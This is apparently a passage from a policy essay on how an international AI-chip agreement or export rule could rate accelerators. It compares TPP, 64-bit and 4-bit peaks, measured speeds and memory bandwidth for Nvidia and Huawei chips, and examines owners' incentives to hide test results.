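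The 2023 rule put a chip in the stricter of two control tiers if its TPP was at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also fell in that tier if its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of advanced circuitry) was at least 5.92. The density test presumably stops a maker from avoiding the 4,800 threshold by splitting a fast chip into several small ones.

Chips below 4,800 fell outside both tiers if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres. For exports that needed only a notification, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) called for a data sheet showing what the chip was designed for and how it was marketed. A treaty between rivals could hardly use that test, because a chip's owner could market it differently.

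Multiplying by bit length corrects only part of the bias towards short formats. It works for the A100 because halving the bits doubles the speed, which leaves its TPP unchanged. Suppose instead that a chip does 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 6,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is 16,000 at 8 bits but 24,000 at 4 bits, and the exporter has to use 24,000 even if the buyer never needs 4-bit arithmetic.

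The correction can also be too large. A chip that does 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second has the same TPP as one that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, the 4-bit chip is four times as fast.

### The 2006 change to 64-bit arithmetic

For more than a decade, the United States rated computers for export control by composite theoretical performance, which included operations on numbers of many lengths. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace that measure with adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit floating-point operations and so excludes shorter formats. The United States made the change in April 2006.

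The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that cheap processors had gained circuits for operations on short numbers, mainly for multimedia. Counting these operations complicated the calculation and overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The old formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that officials considered much more important for national security.

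Officials had considered simply counting processors, or adding the speeds of the memory and the links between processors. They concluded that every alternative suggested since 1999 was either hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

The new formula multiplied a machine's 64-bit peak speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors and by 0.3 if it didn't. Officials chose these weights after studying benchmark results and how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications. The main control threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached that threshold at a peak speed of 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector machine at 0.75 ÷ 0.3, or 2.5 trillion.

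This is a compromise between a design peak and a measurement. Nobody had to test each computer, but the rating still reflected that some designs deliver a smaller share of their peak than others. A chip agreement could use similar weights for broad classes of accelerator, though each side would presumably argue for low weights for its own chips.

By 2023, the export regulations used both approaches. They still limited computers in general by their 64-bit arithmetic, by then at 70 trillion weighted operations per second, but they limited AI chips by TPP. The short formats that officials had removed as a distraction in 2006 were now central because AI used them. An agreement on AI chips would need a procedure for changing its formula if the useful formats changed again.

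### Emulated precision

Another weakness of a formula that counts only one format is that software can use circuits for short numbers to do arithmetic on long ones. This is called emulation, and it works like long multiplication. To multiply 47 by 23 using only small multiplications, you can split them into 40 + 7 and 20 + 3, multiply each part of one by each part of the other, and add the four products: 800 + 120 + 140 + 21 = 1,081. In the same way, a program can split two 16-bit whole numbers into 8-bit halves, do four 8-bit multiplications, and combine the results.

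A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, which need seven 8-bit pieces to hold them. In the simplest scheme, one 64-bit multiplication therefore takes 7 × 7 = 49 8-bit multiplications. A hypothetical chip might do 10 trillion operations per second on its 64-bit circuits and 4,900 trillion on its 8-bit ones. If we ignore the work of splitting and recombining the numbers, the 8-bit circuits could emulate 4,900 ÷ 49 = 100 trillion 64-bit operations per second. A rating based on the chip's 64-bit circuits would be too low by a factor of ten.

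Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota (2024) tested a more refined scheme in *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit*. On Nvidia's consumer graphics cards, which have few 64-bit circuits, they multiplied 64-bit matrices faster than Nvidia's software library. They also sped up a quantum circuit simulation by up to 4.33 times without losing 64-bit accuracy.

Emulating 64-bit arithmetic does not raise the hypothetical chip's TPP. Its 8-bit arithmetic gives a TPP of 4,900 × 8 = 39,200, while the emulated 64-bit arithmetic gives only 100 × 64 = 6,400, because splitting a number into more pieces increases the work faster than it increases the number of bits. A rule that takes the highest TPP across formats already counts the circuits that do the emulation.

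Programmers can also use one long multiplication to do two short ones. For example, 30,007 × 8 = 240,056 contains both 3 × 8 = 24 and 7 × 8 = 56. If an agreement counted raw operations in any format, someone could raise a chip's rating this way. TPP is much less exposed to this, because two 4-bit multiplications packed into one 16-bit multiplication count for only 2 × 4 = 8, while the 16-bit multiplication itself counts for 16.

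### What changes a measurement

The basic test of an accelerator is to multiply two large matrices and divide the number of operations by the time taken. The result depends heavily on the settings.

Clock speed affects the score most directly, because a chip's peak speed is proportional to it. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and both increase the power the chip uses. When the chip reaches its power limit, which is 700 watts for the server version of the H100, it slows its clock. An owner who raised the limit could get a higher score from the same chip.

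Cooling affects the score in a similar way. A hot chip wastes more power as leakage current and may slow down to prevent damage. Liquid cooling can help it sustain a high clock speed. A test that lasts a few seconds may finish before the chip heats up, so the parties would have to decide whether a short burst counted or whether the chip had to hold its speed for an hour.

Small matrices give low scores because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. At its published speed, an H100 needs about 1.1 milliseconds to multiply two 16-bit matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, and only about 0.12 milliseconds to move the numbers to and from memory. With 512 rows and columns, the arithmetic takes about 0.27 microseconds and moving the numbers takes about 0.47 microseconds, so memory limits the speed unless the data is already on the chip.

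A chip's measured speed also depends on how the software divides the work. If it splits a task into 132 equal jobs, each of the H100's 132 blocks gets one and they all finish together. With 133 jobs, one block does a second job while the other 131 sit idle, so the task takes almost twice as long.

Even the numbers in the matrices affect the speed. Horace He, an engineer who worked on the AI software PyTorch, found this by accident and described it in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024). He multiplied matrices with 8,192 rows and columns on an A100. The standard method reached 258 trillion operations per second, and a rival software library reached 288 trillion in its own test program. But when He ran the rival library on the same data as the standard method, it reached only 257 trillion.

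The rival's test program filled the matrices with whole numbers, while He's program used random values. A transistor uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and random values cause more switching, so the chip reached its power limit sooner and slowed its clock. The input data alone accounted for a difference of about 12 percent.

That difference would have moved the A100 into a less strict tier under the 2023 rule. Nvidia's published speed gives the chip a TPP of 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. He's best result gives 288 × 16 = 4,608, and the result with random data gives 4,112. At either measured speed, the A100's performance density would also have been too low for the stricter tier, since the chip covers 826 square millimetres.

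An agreement could specify the matrix size, the power limit and random input data so that laboratories in different countries got comparable results. But those results would leave out any extra speed the owner could get by changing the settings. If the agreement accepted the highest result under any conditions, testers would fill the matrices with zeros, improve the cooling and raise the power limit until they came close to the design peak.

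SALT II offers some support for accepting speeds measured while a chip multiplies zeros, because its limit on release procedures also counted practice releases. Like a practice release, multiplying zeros produces nothing useful, but the chip still runs at a speed it might reach on real work with more power or better cooling.

One option would be to rate each chip at the larger of its published speed and its highest reproducible measurement. START I's 40 percent rule worked similarly. The published figure would set the rating for most commercial chips, and measurements would matter mainly when a maker had published too little.

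### Limits already written in these units

In January 2026, the United States made it easier to apply for licences to export chips to China if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory can test a sample that it selects itself, and it must confirm that the chips' TPP is at or below the figure in the licence application.

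This adds testing to a system built on makers' claims, but it is difficult to confirm an upper limit by testing. TPP is a theoretical peak, so a chip will normally score below it even if the exporter has stated it correctly. A chip with an understated TPP could also score below the stated figure if the laboratory did not find the fastest settings. To rule that out, the laboratory would need to know something about the chip's design.

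The Bureau of Industry and Security does require exporters to state a chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP and to explain any change in its specifications since launch. Such a change could show that chips sold under one name are no longer all the same type.

The same rule limits the total TPP of a chip exported to China to half the total TPP of that chip that American customers have received. Both totals use the same rating, so it cancels out, and the rule in effect limits exports to half the number of chips that American customers have received. The rating would matter if the limit covered several products together.

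A rule from November 2026 does add up different chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export limits by using chips in third countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres that share their work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several buildings. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

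At 15,824 each, it takes about 758 H100s to reach 12 million TPP. Running at their 16-bit peak, they would complete 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 15 days. The number of chips would change if the same threshold used another reading of the H100's speed:

| Basis for the H100's rating | TPP per chip | H100s at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
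| Published dense speed, as in the US rules | 15,824 | 758 |
| Active blocks at the faster clock | 17,128 | 701 |
| Published speed with sparsity | 31,648 | 379 |
| 83% of published speed, roughly what the A100 reached on random data | 13,134 | 914 |

Scher and colleagues write their limit on unmonitored chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. They would allow 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the US measure, that limit is 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP, about a forty-seventh of the threshold for remote access. The limits differ so much partly because the draft treaty is meant to prevent secret training, while the US rule determines when a supplier needs a licence.

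The H100's 16-bit peak is a reasonable basis for a limit on training because it is close to the speed the chip would reach in a real run. Real runs use shorter formats, which are faster, but never reach the peak speed for those formats, and the two effects roughly cancel. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed when they estimate the cost of training on a newer Nvidia chip. On an H100, that would be about 990 trillion operations per second, almost exactly its 16-bit peak.

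A limit in H100-equivalents is also less sensitive to how the parties measure speed. If they counted sparsity for every chip, the H100's figure would double along with the others, and 16 H100s would still be 16 H100-equivalents. Under a fixed limit in TPP, the same change would halve the number of chips allowed.

The choice of format still matters for chips that differ from the H100. Suppose a chip matches the H100 at 16 bits but is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. It counts as one H100-equivalent if rated by its 16-bit speed, so its owner may keep 16 outside monitored facilities. If rated by its highest TPP (989 × 6 × 4 = 23,736), it counts as 1.5 H100-equivalents, and the owner may keep only ten.

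## What ratings would current chips get, and would they measure the right thing?

A list of accelerators modelled on SALT II's list of missiles could rate each chip by at least four numbers: its 16-bit peak, its highest peak in any format, its highest peak weighted by bit length, or the highest speed anyone has measured. Which of two chips ranks higher can depend on the number used.

### Four ratings for eight chips

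The two unweighted columns are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The weighted columns multiply operations by bit length, as TPP does.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | Highest peak in any format | Highest weighted peak | Best measurement, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 (1-bit) | 4,992 | 4,608 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,824 | 12,712 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 36,000 | 30,874 |
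| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | about 28,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 140,000 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 1,500 (8-bit) | about 12,000 | about 10,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | about 500 | 2,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 960 (due late 2027) | about 1,000 | 4,000 (4-bit) | 16,000 | – |

The peak speeds for newer Nvidia chips come from the company's current product pages, which are undated and mostly give sparse figures. For example, Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the dense speed is half that. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for a server with eight chips. Nvidia advertises a chip from Rubin, its newest generation, at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but that is also a sparse figure, and the dense one is 35,000 trillion.

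Huawei publishes less. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to a Huawei conference on 18 September 2025, Xu (2025) put the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 2,000 trillion 4-bit ones, but gave no 16-bit speed. For the 910C, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how much text the chip processes per second, both in total and per trillion operations of capacity. Dividing the total by the per-trillion figure gives an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second. The table assumes that each chip's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed.

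Other estimates differ from this one. Xu credits a system of 384 such chips with up to 300,000 trillion operations per second, or 781 trillion each, though the 300,000 could easily be 289,000 rounded up. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes training models on the same kind of system, and its logs imply a peak of about 353 trillion per chip. Each 910C package holds two identical pieces of silicon, so the logs probably treat each piece as a chip. If one party to an agreement counted packages and multiplied by 353 trillion, it would halve its total.

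Nvidia's listed speed for a chip also depends on the machine that holds it. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 B300s at 1,080,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 15,000 trillion per chip, which is 11 percent more than in the eight-chip server. The gap is the same for the B200, which Nvidia lists at 10,000 trillion per chip in a rack and 9,000 trillion in a server. Different power limits probably explain the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the B300 a limit of 1,400 watts, while the servers that Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* allowed it 1,100.

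These figures are easy to mix up. The B200 and B300 have the same peak 8-bit speed when both are measured in the same server and without sparsity. The comparison in Tom's Hardware makes the B300 look more than twice as fast, at 10,000 trillion operations per second against 4,500 trillion, because it lists the B300's sparse speed in a rack and the B200's dense speed in a server.

Google's TPUv7 would rate close to the B200. Epoch AI counts one TPUv7 as equivalent to 2.3 H100s, which implies about 4,550 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or a weighted rating of about 36,000.

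### The same chips under different rules

The unweighted maximum gives the strangest results. It rates the A100 at two and a half times the H100, its successor, because of the A100's little-used 1-bit circuits. It also rates the Ascend 950 slightly above the H100, 2,000 to 1,979, because the Ascend has 4-bit circuits and the H100 doesn't, although the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits. Weighting by bit length puts the H100 ahead, 15,824 to 8,000.

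The choice of rule also affects whether Huawei's chips appear to be improving. From the 910C to the 950, the highest unweighted speed rises by a third, while the weighted rating falls by a third. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the two logic dies in each chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are easier to make without defects. The 950 therefore has less total arithmetic capacity, but it can split that capacity into more operations on shorter numbers.

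The B300 and the Ascend 950 are a more current pair:

| Basis | B300 | Ascend 950 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Highest peak in any format | 13,500 | 2,000 | 6.75 |
| Highest weighted peak | 54,000 | 8,000 | 6.75 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose an agreement caps the United States and China at 54 billion weighted units each. The United States may own 1 million B300s, and China may own 6.75 million Ascend 950s. The two fleets have equal computing power at 4 bits. But if both sides train in 8-bit formats, China has 50 percent more, because its fleet can do 6.75 million × 1,000 trillion operations per second and the American fleet can do 1 million × 4,500 trillion.

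Basing the cap on 8-bit speeds would instead favor the United States. China could then own only 4.5 million chips, which would match the American fleet at 8 bits but leave the United States with 50 percent more capacity at 4 bits. No single cap would make the two fleets equal in both formats. For now, the question is partly theoretical, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 1.5 million chips of all types in 2026.

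Rating chips by one fixed format is also risky, because chipmakers move circuits from one format to another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compared gaming GPUs with the H100 by their INT8 speed, which was reasonable for those chips. But Nvidia has since removed most of the INT8 circuits from its newest products. According to Nvidia, the dense INT8 peak is about 188 trillion operations per second on a B300 and 250 trillion on a Rubin, compared with 1,979 trillion on an H100. An agreement that counted INT8 operations would treat a Rubin as an eighth of an H100.

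### How close chips come to their peaks

There are two kinds of published speed measurements. Matrix multiplication tests are designed to run the arithmetic circuits as fast as possible, while training reports give the average speed over a real job. Training speeds usually count only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, leaving out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

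*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives both matrix multiplication and training speeds for the H100. The best achievable speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication, which the paper takes from an engineering handbook, is 794.5 trillion operations per second, and the paper's own training runs averaged 558 trillion. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) covers matrix multiplication on the B200. For the B300, *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) gives 4-bit results, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a training figure. Huawei's own engineers report matrix results for the 910C and, in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a training run on 6,000 Ascend chips.

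| Chip | Task | Share of peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit matrix multiplication | 80% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| B200 | 16-bit matrix multiplication | 86% | *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* |
| B300 | 4-bit matrix multiplication | 48–52% | Mazumder and colleagues |
| Ascend 910C | 8-bit matrix multiplication | 77–83% | Zuo and colleagues |
| H100 | Training | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* |
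| B300 | Training | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Ascend | Training | 30% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |

The B200 result is somewhat doubtful. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* also gives the H200 a 16-bit speed of 1,515 trillion operations per second. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100, with a dense peak of 989 trillion, so it can't have done dense multiplication at that speed. The figure is almost exactly the sparse peak of a slower H100 card, listed as 1,513 trillion on *H100*, a page from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud. The 8-bit figures are just as close, at 3,027 and 3,026 trillion. If an agreement accepted any published measurement, this one would give the H200 a rating 53 percent above its dense peak.

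The percentage also depends on which peak is used. The same paper reports 96 percent for the B200 because it divides by a peak of about 2,000 trillion, which its researchers calculated from the clock speed. Dividing by Nvidia's figure of 2,250 trillion gives 86 percent.

On these measurements, the B300 would be rated at about 28,000, below the B200's 30,874, even though Nvidia lists it as equally fast at 8 and 16 bits and 50 percent faster at 4 bits. More testing would probably fix this, since running the B300 at 16 bits should give about the same result as on the B200. But a new chip could have too low a rating for its first year or two.

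The training figures differ even more. Each B300 in the Beam run reached 21 percent of its 16-bit peak, or about 473 trillion operations per second, while each H100 in the *Deep Ignorance* runs delivered 558 trillion. The B300 average drops to 18 percent if the slow periods after restarts are included. The B300 isn't necessarily slower, because the two teams trained different models on different systems. The Beam model activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which usually means more traffic between chips. So a rating based on speeds in real training runs would depend as much on the choice of model as on the chip.

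### Why the gap varies

Software explains much of the difference. Huawei's engineers raised their utilization from 18.9 percent on 4,000 chips to 30.0 percent on 6,000 by choosing a model that suited the hardware and improving how the chips shared the work. Each chip processed about 60 percent more text per second as a result. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's software is still well behind Nvidia's, and that Huawei's chips therefore reach a smaller share of their peak performance in practice.

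Zand and colleagues found a similar effect on identical Nvidia hardware. They tested two clusters of B300s, one of which used a development version of a popular program for running language models. When running a small model, that cluster took 2.1 times as long as the other to begin answering a prompt. If they had tested only one cluster, they would have attributed the delay to the chip.

They also recorded the chips' power use, which helps show whether a slow chip is busy or waiting. On a large image model that does a few big matrix multiplications, the B300 drew 95 percent of its permitted power and beat the B200 by 21 percent. On another image model, which does many small operations, the B300's circuits were idle most of the time. It drew only 36 percent of its permitted power and ran at less than a fifth of the B200's speed. The researchers suspected immature software, but they couldn't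 rule out delays in sending each small operation to the chip.

A chip can also be slow because it has reached its power limit, as in Horace He's tests of the A100. More power would help that chip, but not one that is waiting for instructions or data.

These causes make it hard for a rival to infer from one slow job what a chip could do with better software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best possible utilization for a given task and cluster as an open research problem. Peak ratings avoid this problem but overstate every chip. If they overstated all chips by the same proportion, the error would cancel out when comparing two countries. It doesn't cancel out because Chinese software is weaker, so peak ratings credit China with some speed that its engineers can't yet reach.

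### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

The 4-bit ratings in the table overstate what a chip contributes to training if developers can't train good models in 4-bit formats. It is largely settled that they can in 8-bit formats. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8, an 8-bit format, for most of the arithmetic in training V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which it uses for each piece of text. When DeepSeek compared FP8 and 16-bit training on two smaller models, the FP8 training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit loss.

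The 4-bit evidence is newer and comes from smaller models. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia's researchers trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). They used Nvidia's 4-bit format for most of the arithmetic and kept some sensitive layers in 16 bits. The model's loss was less than 1 percent higher than in an 8-bit run for most of the training, and about 1.5 percent higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent.

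That is a small loss of quality, but Nvidia sells the circuits and had a reason to make the format work. The model also had only 12 billion parameters, far fewer than V3, and larger models could behave differently. Nvidia is evidently confident in the format, since it now lists a 4-bit "training" speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin. Its earlier product pages presented 4-bit arithmetic mainly as a way to run finished models.

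Not everyone has moved to short formats. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, still uses the B300's 16-bit peak as its yardstick for training. A single rating has to serve developers who train in 16, 8 and 4 bits, but the newest American chips' speeds in those formats are no longer in the ratio 1:2:4. On Rubin, the ratio is 1:4.4:8.75.

### Generating text depends on memory

Arithmetic ratings are less informative about running models than about training them. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, because they are too large to keep beside the arithmetic circuits.

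A model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. A B300 reads 8 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes about 8.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires two operations per weight, and those 140 billion operations take about 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, so doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

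Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. In this example, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would take equal time with about 280 users. But the chip also stores data on each user's conversation, which it must read separately. This data takes up memory and limits how many users the chip can serve.

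The Ascend 910C would have the same rating whatever its task, but its speed varies widely. Zuo and colleagues ran a compressed version of DeepSeek's R1 model on these chips. Each chip processed 5,655 tokens of users' prompts per second, which depends mainly on arithmetic because the chip can handle all the words of a prompt together. When writing answers, it produced 1,943 tokens per second for 96 users. When the operator required a new token for each user every 15 milliseconds, the chip could serve only eight users and produced 538 tokens per second.

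Huawei's comparison with the H100 suggests the same thing. The H100 has an 8-bit peak about 32 percent higher than the 910C's, but it generated only 12 percent more tokens per second, even though it was serving more users. Its memory is about 5 percent faster, based on the 3.2 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware lists for the 910C. Huawei compared its own tuned system with other people's results, so the exact gap is uncertain.

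A chip with a higher rating can even generate text more slowly. The B300's weighted rating is 50 percent above the B200's, but Zand and colleagues found that eight B200s generated 24 to 27 percent more text than eight B300s with a 70-billion-parameter model. Both chips have about the same memory bandwidth. The tests used 8-bit and 16-bit formats, so the B300's extra 4-bit circuits didn't help, and its software was less mature.

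Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 would be the hardest case for an agreement. According to Xu, both use the same compute die, so every rule based on arithmetic performance would give them the same rating. But Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4. With the 70-gigabyte model, one user would wait 44 milliseconds per token on the 950PR and 17.5 on the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing answers and for training.

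The choice of measure also changes national totals. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic performance and 3.2 percent measured by memory bandwidth.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. An arithmetic rating suits a limit on training runs, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An agreement to limit how many AI agents a country can run would also need a limit on memory bandwidth, like the one in the American licensing rules for chip exports to China. The two purposes overlap because developers now train models partly by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones.

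### Phantom computing power

An owner who trains only in 16-bit formats gets no benefit from a chip's faster 4-bit circuits but may still have to count them toward its rating. The table shows how much of each chip's weighted rating such an owner would leave unused, even when running the chip at full 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Weighted rating | 16-bit capacity, weighted | Unused share |
|---|---|---|---|
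| H100 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 0% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 0% |
| B300 | 54,000 | 36,000 | 33% |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 64,000 | 54% |
| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0% |

An owner of 100,000 B300s would use 5.4 billion units of its allowance but get only 3.6 billion units of 16-bit capacity. The difference of 1.8 billion equals the 16-bit capacity of another 50,000 B300s. Without weighting, the overcount would be far larger, because a B300 would count as 13,500 while delivering 2,250 at 16-bit, leaving five-sixths of its rating unused.

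A third of the B300's rating would be phantom capability, the same share as for a Trident II missile that counted as twelve warheads but carried eight. The overall share was smaller in the Congressional Budget Office's sample forces because most of the other weapons carried as many warheads as they counted for. A fleet made up entirely of B300s or Rubins would have no accurately rated chips to lower the share. As with the Trident II, the overcounting would mainly disadvantage the United States, since the Ascend 950 gets the same weighted rating from its 4-bit and 8-bit speeds.

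Owners can partly avoid this disadvantage, however. A Rubin owner who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can use the whole rating, because Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same weighted result. A B300 owner would have to switch to 4-bit training to do so.

Supporters of a maximum-tested rule would reply that the unused capacity is real, because the 4-bit circuits are already in the chip and an owner can start using them by changing software. A phantom warhead didn't exist, so the Navy would have had to obtain one and load it onto a missile in port. Breakout is therefore quicker with chips and harder to see from outside. An owner who plans to run finished models in 4-bit formats also needs no new training method.

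The circuits can also do work that their designers didn't intend. Mazumder and colleagues used 4-bit multiplications to emulate 64-bit ones on a B300. Each 64-bit matrix product took 59 products at 4 bits, but the chip does 4-bit operations about 10,800 times as fast as 64-bit ones. The theoretical speedup is therefore 10,800 ÷ 59, or about 183 times, and they measured a speedup of up to 83 times.

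This trick wouldn't help someone who wanted to train in 16 bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has eight significant bits, and FP4 has two. The simplest scheme would split each BF16 number into four pieces, so each BF16 multiplication would take 4 × 4 = 16 FP4 multiplications. A B300 can do only six FP4 multiplications in the time its 16-bit circuits take to do one in BF16, so using those circuits would be faster. The unused capacity is useful only to an owner whose models work well enough with 4-bit arithmetic.

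The weighted rating may be too low for an owner whose models can train in 4 bits. Moving from 16 to 4 bits multiplies a B300's peak speed by six, but the weighted rating is only one and a half times its 16-bit capacity. On a B200, the same move quadruples the speed and adds nothing to the rating. If large models train almost as well in 4 bits as Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model did, the rating leaves out much of the chip's usable capacity, and the breakout risk lies in that missing capacity.

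## How would the rule affect chip testing?

Rating missiles by their tests worked because a rival could watch the tests, and because commanders were unlikely to rely on a payload that had never been flight-tested. Neither condition carries over well to chips. An engineer can test an accelerator in a few minutes, for little more than the cost of the electricity, and try different settings the same afternoon, without anyone outside the building seeing the results.

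Data centre operators also like to test a configuration before they rely on it, but they can do so in private. They also need less testing than missile operators do, because they can restart a training run from the last saved copy if an untried setting crashes it, whereas a missile can be used only once.

When the US Navy dropped the Trident II flight with all twelve stations, its engineers lost whatever the flight would have taught them. A chip's owner, however, can run the test, use the faster settings and tell nobody. A maximum-tested rule would therefore discourage owners from showing fast results much more than from obtaining them.

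### What a secret result is worth

Suppose an agreement caps each side at 1,000,000 units and rates a type of chip at 10 units, so that a side may own 100,000 of them. One side's engineers then find settings at which each chip delivers 12.5 units. If they publish the result, the rating rises to 12.5 and their side may own only 80,000 chips, 20 percent fewer. If they keep it secret, their side keeps all 100,000 chips, which deliver 1,250,000 units, 25 percent over the cap.

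More generally, an owner at the cap gets this much computing power:

actual computing power = cap × (true speed ÷ rating)

If the rating is accurate, the fraction is always one. Better engineering then saves the owner money, because 80,000 chips cost less and use less power than 100,000, but it adds computing power only if the owner hides the improvement.

An owner well below the cap has no such reason to hide a test result. If it has 50,000 of these chips, it uses 500,000 units of its allowance at the old rating and 625,000 at the new one, so it can publish the result without giving up any chips. It might want to hide the result if it expected to reach the cap while the chips were still in use.

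The agreement could require owners to report their private results. Hiding a fast result would then be a violation rather than a loophole, but owners would have the same incentive to hide it unless the rival had some chance of finding out.

### When publishing pays

Companies that sell chips have a strong reason to publish test results that show their chips are fast. In an earnings release, Nvidia cited an outside benchmark in which its Blackwell Ultra chips ran AI agents with up to 50 times the performance of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Chip makers also have to impress investors. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025) reports that two Chinese chip designers were seeking stock market listings to pay for research.

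But a maker can privately persuade its customers of what a chip delivers. Suppose buyers in the example pay $30,000 for a chip they believe delivers 10 units and $37,500 for one they believe delivers 12.5. All the buyers are in the same country, under the cap of 1,000,000.

| What the maker does | Chips sold | Revenue | Computing power in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 100,000 | $3.00 billion | 1,000,000 |
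| Publishes | 80,000 | $3.00 billion | 1,000,000 |
| Tells only its buyers | 100,000 | $3.75 billion | 1,250,000 |

Telling only the buyers is best for both the maker and the buyers. It is practical with a few large customers who will sign a confidentiality agreement, but unworkable with thousands of small ones.

Suppose the maker also sells chips in countries outside the cap, where buyers will pay the higher price only if they see a published result. Publishing earns the maker an extra $7,500 on each of these sales but gives up $750 million at home. Publishing is therefore more profitable once the maker sells more than 100,000 chips abroad. The break-even point would actually be somewhat lower, because a maker that publishes has 20,000 fewer chips to build for its home market.

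In this example, a company is better off publishing if it has a large market outside the cap, and better off keeping the result secret if it sells to a few big customers at home or makes chips for its own use. But if the country is at its cap, a published result leaves it with less computing power however much the maker earns abroad, so the government might order the maker to keep the result secret.

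### The ratchet effect

Economists call a similar problem in Soviet-style planning the ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) wrote that current performance partly determines future targets in almost all economic planning. A factory manager who does well this year gets a harder target next year, so managers have a reason to do less well.

Suppose a manager earns $10 for every unit above the target and loses $10 for every unit below it, and each year's target is the previous year's output. One extra unit brings in $10 now but costs $10 next year, because the target is one unit higher. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth $9.09 today, so the manager gains only 91 cents. If the extra unit takes more than 91 cents' worth of effort, the manager won't produce it.

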